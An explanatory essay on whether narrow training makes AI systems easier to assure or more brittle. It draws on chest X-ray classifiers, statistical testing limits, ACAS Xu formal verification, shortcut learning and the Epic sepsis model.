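# Whether Narrow Training Makes AI Systems Easier to Assure or More Brittle

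## What does it mean for an AI system to be narrow, and what is in dispute?

Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing Go, translating text or finding disease in X-rays. General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, handles a wide range of tasks, including many that its developers never trained it for. Before a hospital or a transport regulator can rely on either kind, someone has to provide assurance, which means justified confidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Machine learning makes this hard. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, has pointed out that control theory lets engineers show that an aircraft has an extremely low chance of failure, but that modern machine learning methods come with no such guarantees. Some researchers think narrowness makes assurance easier, since a system with one bounded job leaves less to check.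 Others think narrow training makes it harder, because a model that has learned from only one kind of data tends to fail when the data change.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two neural networks to flag 14 findings on chest X-rays, such as edema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart. A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of cases it learned from. These networks learned from about 76,000 X-rays from one hospital, the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland, so their training distribution reflected that hospital's patients, equipment and mix of diseases. The team then tested the networks on another 21,834 X-rays from patients who were not in the training set. This is a held-out test, which uses cases from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. The better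 network averaged 0.847, which means that, given a random X-ray with a particular finding and another without it, the network gives the X-ray with the finding a higher score about 85% of the time.

A hospital that buys such a model cares how it performs on the hospital's own patients. A system's deployment distribution is the range and frequency of cases it is used on, and a distribution shift is any difference between those cases and the ones used to train and test it. Chapagai and colleagues ran the networks, unchanged, on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Among the Stanford X-rays with these details recorded, the median patient age was 62, compared with 48 at NIH. Most were also taken with the beam passing through the chest from front to back, which is usual for people too ill to stand, while most NIH images were taken from back to front.

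At Stanford the better network caught edema in only one of the 121 X-rays that showed it (0.8%), down from 42% at NIH. It still ranked X-rays with edema above X-rays without it 83% of the time, so the problem was the cutoff score for raising a flag, which the team had tuned on NIH data. In Hanoi the average ranking score rose from 0.829 to 0.893 across the ten findings the team could compare, perhaps because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, while the NIH labels came from mining written reports.

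Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance under a distribution shift that a competent person would handle. The edema result fits this definition, since radiologists read the same Stanford X-rays to produce the answer key. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, describes a brittle system as one that functions well within some bounds and poorly outside them, and argues that neither is certain for deep neural networks. The X-ray networks offer limited support for this argument. The better one missed more than half of the edema cases even on X-rays from the source it was trained on, and the other caught 70% of cases of collapsed lung tissue at Stanford but 50% at NIH.

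### Four things that "narrow" can mean

Most people would readily call the NIH classifier narrow, but the word covers four separate properties. Narrow training data come from a small part of the world, such as one hospital. A narrow task means that users can ask the system to do only a few things. Narrow operating limits tightly restrict where and when the system is approved for use; engineers call these limits the operational design domain. Narrow permissions mean that the system's outputs can affect little unless a person or another program acts on them.

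Advocates of specialization define it in different ways. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, so a system can be very large internally and still be specialized. They accept that the count depends on how one describes the tasks: one could describe a language model that translates messages on a social media platform as doing social media, translation, or merely next-word prediction. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, reserves "narrow" for AI that developers deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks, and must retrain for anything else. If a company lets users reach a chatbot only through a "translate" button, the chatbot is specialized by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition but general by Aguirre's.

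Real systems combine these properties in different ways. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the Go world champion, is narrow in both data and task because it learned from Go and plays Go. TranslateGemma has a narrow task but broad data. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a general model, was trained further on translated texts and then tested on 55 language pairs. The resulting model kept Gemma's ability to handle images and got better at translating text inside pictures, although it wasn't trained to do that. Its network can therefore do much more than the narrow job people give it.

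The reverse combination, a general-purpose system trained on narrow data, is rarer. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built talkie, a language model trained only on English text published before 1931. Its chat version learned to follow instructions from sources including etiquette manuals and encyclopedias of the period, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. Users can ask it about anything, but its answers reflect the period of its training text. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it describes a 2026 with steamships, railroads and penny novels.

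Operating limits are easiest to see in driverless cars. In a statement filed with California regulators, Waymo (2026) lists an operational design domain that includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and every speed limit. But its cars must also stay inside an approved deployment area, which the state's motor vehicle department enlarged in November 2025. The training is broad. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes large "teacher" models whose "rich world understanding" the company transfers to smaller models that can run in the car, a technique called distillation. A separate layer of software then checks each path that the driving model proposes, which restricts what the model is permitted to do.

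A system can also have broad permissions and a narrow task. ChestLink identifies adult chest X-rays that show nothing wrong. It reports and signs off those X-rays automatically, without a radiologist reading them, according to *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the product page of its current owner, Sectra. It holds a Class IIb certificate in Europe (AuntMinnie, *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*), the second-highest risk class for medical devices there. If it only suggested an order for the radiologist's worklist, a missed edema would delay the radiologist's reading, but because it can sign off X-rays, a missed edema could mean that no doctor ever looks at the image.

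Lawmakers have also had to choose among these properties. The law firm Freshfields explains that Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act lets a provider declare that a system in an otherwise high-risk area is not high-risk if it performs a "narrow procedural task", such as turning unstructured data into structured data. This condition restricts the system's task but not the data used to train the model.

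### Three kinds of model

Much of the disagreement depends on which kinds of model people compare. Developers train a specialist model from scratch on data for one task or domain, as with AlphaGo. A generalist model learns from broad data, and people then use it for a task without training it further. A fine-tuned specialist also learns from broad data first, but then gets further training for one task, as TranslateGemma did. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) observes that most domain-specific models today are fine-tuned general models, with a few notable exceptions. Strictly speaking, even the NIH classifier is fine-tuned, because its networks first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. But those photographs are very different from X-rays, and all of the classifier's medical training data came from one hospital.

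*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compared all three in robotics: controllers trained from scratch on a single task, a controller trained on many tasks, and fine-tuned versions of that controller. When the researchers changed the conditions, the fine-tuned controllers widened their overall lead over the single-task ones. The broadly trained controller had a more mixed record without fine-tuning. In simulation under changed conditions, it was reliably better than the single-task controller on 4 of 16 tasks and reliably worse on 2, and in one of the changed conditions it did worse overall. The study can therefore be cited for or against broad training, depending on whether the fine-tuned controllers or the one without fine-tuning is compared with the single-task controllers.

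The choice of comparison model matters just as much for a fine-tuned specialist, which may look robust next to a model trained from scratch but brittle next to the general model it came from. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), for example, a model with extra training on one distribution of problems beat its base model on similar problems, lost that advantage as the problems grew less similar, and did worse than the base model on the most unfamiliar ones.

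### The arguments on each side

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for specialization largely from computer security. They argue that general models need huge, mixed collections of web data, in which private or malicious material is harder to find and remove, and that their many parameters and long inputs give attackers more opportunities. When engineers build a system out of specialized modules, they can test each module separately, sometimes prove it correct, and give it only the access it needs. The main example is SHA-256, a standard function for fingerprinting data, which cryptographers have been able to study for decades because it does one thing. This example favors their case because SHA-256 has an exact specification, and they concede that systems that learn from data are not well suited to one.

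They also present Stein's paradox, a good statistical argument against their own position. Under standard assumptions, someone estimating three or more unrelated quantities can lower the total expected squared error by pooling the data, rather than estimating each quantity from its own data alone. They reply that pooling may take much more computation and that it lets one malicious contributor spoil the estimates for everybody. They could also reply that the theorem concerns only the total error, so pooling can still worsen the estimate of any single quantity, which may be all that the user of a specialized system cares about.

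Aguirre values narrow systems mainly because they are predictable. A chess program may make moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess, whereas GPT-4 was trained to generate text and gained abilities its trainers had not predicted. Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine generality with high autonomy and high intelligence, and would let developers escape the strictest legal liability by showing that a system is narrow, weak or passive. This argument is about scope, and a system can stay within its scope and still do its job badly, as the NIH classifier did at Stanford, where it only flagged findings on chest X-rays.

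Michaud and colleagues add that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, and that researchers may find it easier to understand how they work and verify their properties. People might also be less likely to lose control of AI in a world of narrow tools, because acting independently takes a wide range of skills. They offer these points as motivation and do not test them; their experiments concern how to make narrow models. Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) takes the same hope much further, with general capability coming from many task-focused services instead of one general agent.

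The claim against narrowness is that narrowly trained models break more easily under distribution shift. A model trained on data from one source cannot distinguish patterns that hold everywhere from those that hold only in that source, so it uses whichever ones work. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* phrases the hypothesis as "brittle heuristics rather than robust skills". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an AI system for racing drones that beat the Swiss champion by half a second but lost easily to human champions after a slight change to the track. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models trained on single public collections of X-rays did well on held-out tests from the same collection but consistently poorly on other collections, and that changing the network's design did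 not fix the problem.

None of these cases shows that a broader model would have done better, so they don't establish the claim. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports a tuberculosis classifier that was nearly perfect on its held-out test but much worse on two outside groups of patients, and warns that a different training set or some adaptation might change the result. It is also unclear how broad the training would need to be. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) found that the robustness of models that read tissue slides depended much more on the variety of the training data and the design of the network than on size, but that variety was within one medical specialty, which is far narrower than the whole web.

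Advocates of narrowness grant part of the objection. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a tool fitted too closely to one setting may not work outside it, and Aguirre allows that narrow systems may have weaknesses in unusual cases. Aguirre is particularly troubled by self-driving cars, because driving looks like a narrow task but seems to require extensive knowledge of the world before anyone can trust a machine with it. Michaud and colleagues, by contrast, cite driving as a domain that does not require training on a broad body of text. As a compromise, Aguirre suggests devoting perhaps half of a computing budget to general training and the rest to great skill in a narrower range of tasks. The result would be a fine-tuned specialist with underlying general abilities of the kind that made GPT-4 hard to predict.

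## Why might a narrow system be easier to test?

Testing requires deciding which outputs count as failures, which is often easy for a bounded task. For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, engineers built a prototype in which neural networks replace a large table that maps each situation in the air to a piece of advice. A computer can therefore check any number of the networks' answers against the table. Systems that read chest X-rays are harder to test because radiologists have to supply the correct answers and sometimes disagree. A general chatbot is harder still, because sound legal advice, a good poem and working code have little in common, and people may not agree on what makes the poem good. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that AI projects often have no explicit functional requirements, which leaves no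 basis for assurance.

A bounded task also lets testers draw their cases from real use. A hospital can pick chest X-rays at random from those it took last year, and the sample will roughly match the cases the system will see. This is much harder for a general assistant, because its users can bring it new kinds of request at any time. Developers often rely instead on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of chosen problems. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, typical benchmarking is not statistically valid testing, which requires random selection from the mix of cases seen in use. The same criticism applies to a narrow model tested on a public collection of X-rays.

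Engineers also have to list the dangerous failures before they can test for them. In HAZOP, a standard method, analysts consider what would happen if each output of a system were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding prompts such as "is a lie" and "is biased". An analyst can go through the outputs of an X-ray classifier this way, because it has few outputs and the setting is known. For a general-purpose system, the analyst would have to consider everything people might ask it to do and everywhere they might use it. A narrow job can also remove hazards. A medical-advice system doesn't need its underlying language model to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its builders can block such requests.

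But even when a system has few functions, analysts may not find all its hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Jatho and colleagues, who analyzed two systems with narrow tasks, one for monitoring drug prescriptions and one for face recognition in criminal justice. In both systems, the analysts found previously unrecognized hazards that arose from the social setting as well as the technology.

### How many tests does a claim need?

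Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases and a tester tries n independent cases. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. If the tester sees none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

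If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the results support the claim that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, because a system with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 less than 5% of the time. A claim of fewer than 1 in a million needs about 3 million tests without a failure. If the system fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to support the 1 in 1,000 claim.

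These numbers are large compared with the test sets for many narrow systems. If the NIH classifier had made no mistakes on its 21,834 held-out X-rays, that would have supported a failure rate below about 1 in 7,300. A claim about one type of failure rests on fewer cases. For example, only X-rays that show edema can reveal whether a classifier misses it. The Stanford set had 121 of them, so even a perfect score would not have ruled out a miss rate of up to 2.5%. The cases must also be independent for these limits to hold, and ten X-rays of one patient provide less information than ten X-rays of different patients.

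### One use against 200

Suppose a hospital wants to show that a system with one use, such as flagging collapsed lungs, fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. The system has to handle a sample of 3,000 cases without failing, and staff need one definition of failure and one hazard analysis. An assistant with 200 uses, from summarizing referral letters to answering questions about drug doses, would have to pass 600,000 tests to meet the same standard for each use. Staff would also need 200 samples, 200 definitions of failure and 200 hazard analyses. A computer can run the tests quickly, but experts have to do the rest, and their work probably accounts for most of the cost.

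The hospital might try to save work by drawing a total of 3,000 cases from all 200 uses. If the assistant passes them all, its overall failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but each use has had only about 15 tests, assuming all are equally common. If the assistant gets drug doses wrong one time in five and never fails at anything else, its overall failure rate is a fifth of one two-hundredth, or 1 in 1,000, so the combined test has a 5% chance of missing the problem.

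Separate tests can mislead too. Suppose each of the 200 uses fails once in 1,000 cases, and the hospital switches on only those that pass all 3,000 of their tests. About ten will pass by luck. But combining many separate bounds exaggerates the overall risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, because it is very unlikely that every use is as bad as its own bound allows. If all 600,000 tests passed, the average of the 200 bounds would still be 1 in 1,000, while treating the tests as one large sample would give an overall bound of 1 in 200,000.

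Multiplying by 200 may also overstate the work, because the uses of a general model are related. A model that summarizes referral letters well can probably summarize discharge letters too, so success at one is some evidence about the other. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a similar argument for conventional software, that confidence in one product could carry over to another like it. They accepted the logic but knew of no convincing measure of similarity. They asked, for example, how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire control system. Testers of a general model would likewise need to know how similar its uses are before they could cut the number of tests for each one.

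The number of uses to test depends on what people do with a system, not on its training data. A hospital that uses a general language model only to summarize referral letters has one use to test, and 3,000 clean summaries are as good evidence for this model as for one trained only on such letters. Narrow training has a different advantage. Developers who train their own model can choose the data with particular hazards in mind, which Bloomfield and Rushby note is not possible for people who build on a ready-made general model. To address racial bias, for example, they suggest assigning race at random in the training records rather than deleting it, because a model trained without race may use zip codes as a substitute.

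### Checking every input at once

Even millions of tests leave gaps between the tested cases. For some small systems, engineers can close those gaps with formal verification, which proves that a system has a stated property for every input in some region. The best-known example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. Forty-five small networks could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

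Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the encounters were chosen at random and the system failed in none of them, the 3/n rule would support a failure rate below 1 in 500,000. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected in *Reluplex* that such testing cannot show that the networks are free of faults, because their inputs vary continuously and they could give bad advice in cases between the simulated ones.

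Reluplex relies on the simplicity of the network's parts. A network has 300 internal nodes, and each one adds up its weighted inputs and has two possible settings: it passes on the total if that is positive, or zero otherwise. If engineers know which nodes are passing on zero, they can treat the network as a set of linear equations. A standard algorithm called simplex can then determine whether any input in a region leads to forbidden advice. But 300 nodes allow 2^300 combinations of settings, too many to check individually. Reluplex starts with values that may break the rules for some nodes, repairs them one at a time, and tries both settings of a node only when repeated repairs have failed. Katz and colleagues found that settling about 10% of the nodes this way was often enough to determine the rest. The search ends with either a proof that no input in the region leads to forbidden advice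 or an example of one that does. In the worst case it can still take impractically long, because the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The team checked ten properties. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. For a property about distant, slow aircraft, they obtained proofs for 41 networks after about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input on which a network disagreed with the table, and planned to fix this by retraining. Another property was false for 35 networks, but the team judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. So even for a task this small, the engineers had written down a requirement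 they didn't really need. The proofs cover only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision.

Expectations of verification tools have risen since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, although some originally took days to verify. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the properties checked for image classifiers cover only small changes to the pixels of particular photographs, whereas an ACAS Xu property can cover every encounter of a certain kind.

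Verification is still far from handling the models that run chatbots. One set of problems in the competition uses transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, but its designers cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. In another set, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools check only a tiny classifier that works from those numbers. The tools also make mistakes. Under the stricter scoring, the winning tool settled 2,575 problems with no recorded errors, but three of the other six gave some wrong answers or failed to support some answers with a valid counterexample. Because of rounding, some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the 2017 method to convolutional networks, a common type for images, and still cites ACAS Xu as the sign that the technique could work on real-world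 networks.

ACAS Xu is easy to verify because its networks are small and have few inputs, but a narrow task doesn't guarantee either. An X-ray classifier has a narrow task but takes in thousands of pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels amount to edema. Engineers might prove that small changes to one X-ray don't change the result, but this wouldn't show that the result was right. Michaud and colleagues hope that narrow systems will be easier to verify, which seems most plausible for systems that are also small and whose inputs have a clear physical meaning.

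### Where testing runs out

Most narrow systems will therefore depend heavily on testing, which cannot support claims of very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.1 million years, on average, to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. The calculation depends only on the failure rate, so it applies equally to narrow and general systems.

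The problem also arises at less extreme rates. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents on American roads at a little over 10 per billion miles. To support a claim that a driverless car has fewer than 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, its developer would need about 300 million miles without one. If the developer changed the software during testing, it would also have to argue that the earlier miles still counted.

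Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the limit. The first is to fix each bug that testing reveals and project the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. To establish that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would need as much testing as before.

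They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them fast. If a system gets one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes 1.3 years. Many narrow AI systems are fast enough for this, but each test also needs a known correct answer, and 1.3 years of testing comes to about 400 million cases. This would be feasible if the answers could be generated automatically, but hardly if a radiologist had to provide them.

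Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. If the observer starts with no opinion about the system and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it works for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has even odds of surviving another t₀ hours, and even odds of a billion hours without failure require a billion hours of clean testing. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must already believe the system has those odds before testing starts. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify so much confidence, because even after ten successes in ten projects, their formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will succeed.

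Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. Engineers of conventional systems get this prior confidence from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that kind of understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, because training produces the internal workings and people cannot inspect them in enough detail. They prefer to surround AI components with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. Proofs like those for ACAS Xu could supply some of the missing confidence, but only about properties that someone has thought to state.

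Regulators have partly accepted the limit. In 1993, according to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear industry guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure would support a claim at that level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing even at its strictest level, while recognizing that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby think that valid statistical testing could be enough for some AI systems with specific functions, where a failure poses no immediate threat to life. A narrow task helps most at these modest reliability levels, where one team can realistically collect the thousands or tens of thousands of tests needed.

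All of these testing figures assume that the tests and later use draw on the same mix of cases. The 3/n rule assumes a single failure rate, p, which depends on that mix as well as on the system. Littlewood and Strigini observed that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. If a classifier passes 3,000 tests at one hospital and another hospital then installs it, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for the first hospital. A proof is less exposed to this problem because it covers every input in its region, however often each one occurs, but it still depends on the sensors reporting the situation correctly.

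## Why can a system pass its tests and still fail in use?

Training adjusts a model until it gets most of the training data right, and the model can use any cue that helps. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so ink was associated with cancer in the training images. A patient who has not yet seen a doctor has no ink for the network to rely on. A held-out test can't expose this problem because its images have the same ink, and a network that ignored the ink would probably score worse. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*,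 argue that many of deep learning's failures come from shortcuts, and that animals and people may learn them too.

Narrow training data make shortcuts more likely because they contain few cases in which relying on the cue gives the wrong answer. If the training images had included many harmless moles marked with ink and many unmarked cancers, relying on ink would have caused errors, and training would have reduced the network's reliance on it.

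A system can pass its tests and still fail in use even when its task is tiny and the rules are fully known. Karel is a teaching language for short programs that move a robot around a grid and have it pick up and put down markers. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, trained a model to write a Karel program from five pairs of grids, each showing the state before and after the program runs. The model got 73.5% of the held-out test right. When the team kept the same programs but generated new grids with a more even spread of sizes, walls and markers, accuracy fell to 27.9%.

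The model was right on 99% of held-out programs with no loops or conditions. But when the team generated new programs of this kind, the model solved only 16% of those with a single action, such as "turn left". Every program in the original data had at least two actions, at least one of which was "move". Retraining on more varied grids helped a great deal, though the task was just as narrow and only the data had changed. On one set of grids crowded with markers, accuracy rose from 1.3% to 70.2%.

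### Pneumonia detectors that recognized the hospital

A well-known medical example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but in about 1% of the others. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and X-rays there were also labeled as pneumonia more liberally.

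The team trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. On held-out X-rays from the two hospitals combined, the network trained on both had a ranking score of 0.931 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It scored 0.815 at Indiana, which had supplied no training data. It also scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone. The combined score was higher because the network could gain by telling the hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking for pneumonia, scores 0.861 on the combined set.

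Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were split differently between Mount Sinai and NIH. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on the held-out test and 0.732 at Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH had 0.1%, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the network clearly raised its held-out score with a skill that was useless in Indiana.

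This study is mixed evidence against narrow training. The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other large hospital, but not measurably worse at Indiana. A network could use differences between hospitals as a shortcut only after the team added a second hospital, so in this respect broader data made things worse. But the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score at Indiana, 0.815 against 0.725 and 0.756, although with so few cases this could be chance. It may have been the best network to install even though its held-out score was the most misleading of the three.

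The problem can also occur within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

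### Many models with the same score

When a shortcut improves the held-out score, a model retrained on the same data will tend to learn the shortcut again. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem, where a good model can be learned from the data but the held-out test can't distinguish it from worse ones. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on the held-out test.

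Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. If β is 0.5 and D is 10, or β is 0.9 and D is 2, the growth rate is 0.4. Infections rise by about half each day in both cases, so the early data can't distinguish them. But under the standard equations, 48% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 12% in the second. The forecast depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the value of D from which the fitting starts.

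The team found the same thing in real genetic data when they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from people's genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a predictor can use one in place of another, and each of the 1,000 used a different random selection. The predictors performed about equally well on held-out data from British participants in a large health study, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. A predictor's rank on the British test was only weakly related to its rank on the other, with a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order. The standard way of choosing variants did no better than the random selections.

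Neural networks have the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as a network's starting values. All 50 scored about 75.9% on held-out images. They ran similar experiments on medical images, language and health records, and in each area found models that tied on the held-out test but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. A developer who retrains a model and gets the same held-out score therefore can't assume the new version will do as well as the old one at a new hospital.

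Broader data can rule out some of the tied models. Knowledge of the subject can too, and here a narrow task may be an advantage. Epidemiologists, for example, can estimate D from studies of how long patients carry a virus, and β from surveys of how often people meet. The equivalent for a general assistant is harder to see.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported ranking scores of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67%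 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis.

The often-cited failure to transfer to new patients only partly explains why Epic's sepsis model was less accurate than claimed. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the clinician had acted. The model also took antibiotics as an input, so it could partly "predict" sepsis from a doctor's response to it. A held-out test with Epic's definition would have counted these predictions as correct. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients.

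The model's performance also depended on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Its ranking score ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, roughly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. The new version is still a narrow model, so narrow models can perform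 well across hospitals. But every site had adjusted it to local data first, and the study can't show how it would have performed without that adjustment.

Even after the adjustment, hospitals could not safely copy each other's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At these cutoffs, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged at each site did not have sepsis.

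The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model isn't reliable for them. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and the 0.82 doesn't measure how well the model detects them. The model was already in use, so its alerts may have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Because the study's definition of sepsis depended on those orders, the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was.

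### Two failure rates

Suppose the cases that a system meets in use are either familiar, meaning similar to its training data, or unfamiliar. Let p be the share of unfamiliar cases (in the 3/n rule, p was the failure rate). Then:

total failure rate = (1 − p) × failure rate on familiar cases + p × failure rate on unfamiliar cases

In an invented example, a specialist system fails on 0.1% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones, meaning cases unlike its training data. A broadly trained system fails on 0.5% of the same familiar cases and 5% of the same unfamiliar ones. It may have been trained on cases similar to the unfamiliar ones, which would be one reason it fails on fewer of them.

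| Share of unfamiliar cases (p) | Specialist's failures per 100,000 cases | Rival's failures per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 500 |
| 1% | 399 | 545 |
| 5% | 1,595 | 725 |
| 10% | 3,090 | 950 |

The specialist's total failure rate is 0.001 + 0.299p and the rival's is 0.005 + 0.045p. They are equal when 0.254p = 0.004, or p ≈ 0.016, so the specialist is safer as long as fewer than about 1.6% of cases are unfamiliar. This threshold depends heavily on the specialist's failure rate on unfamiliar cases, which is usually the hardest number to find. If that rate were 10% instead of 30%, the specialist would be safer up to about 7.4%.

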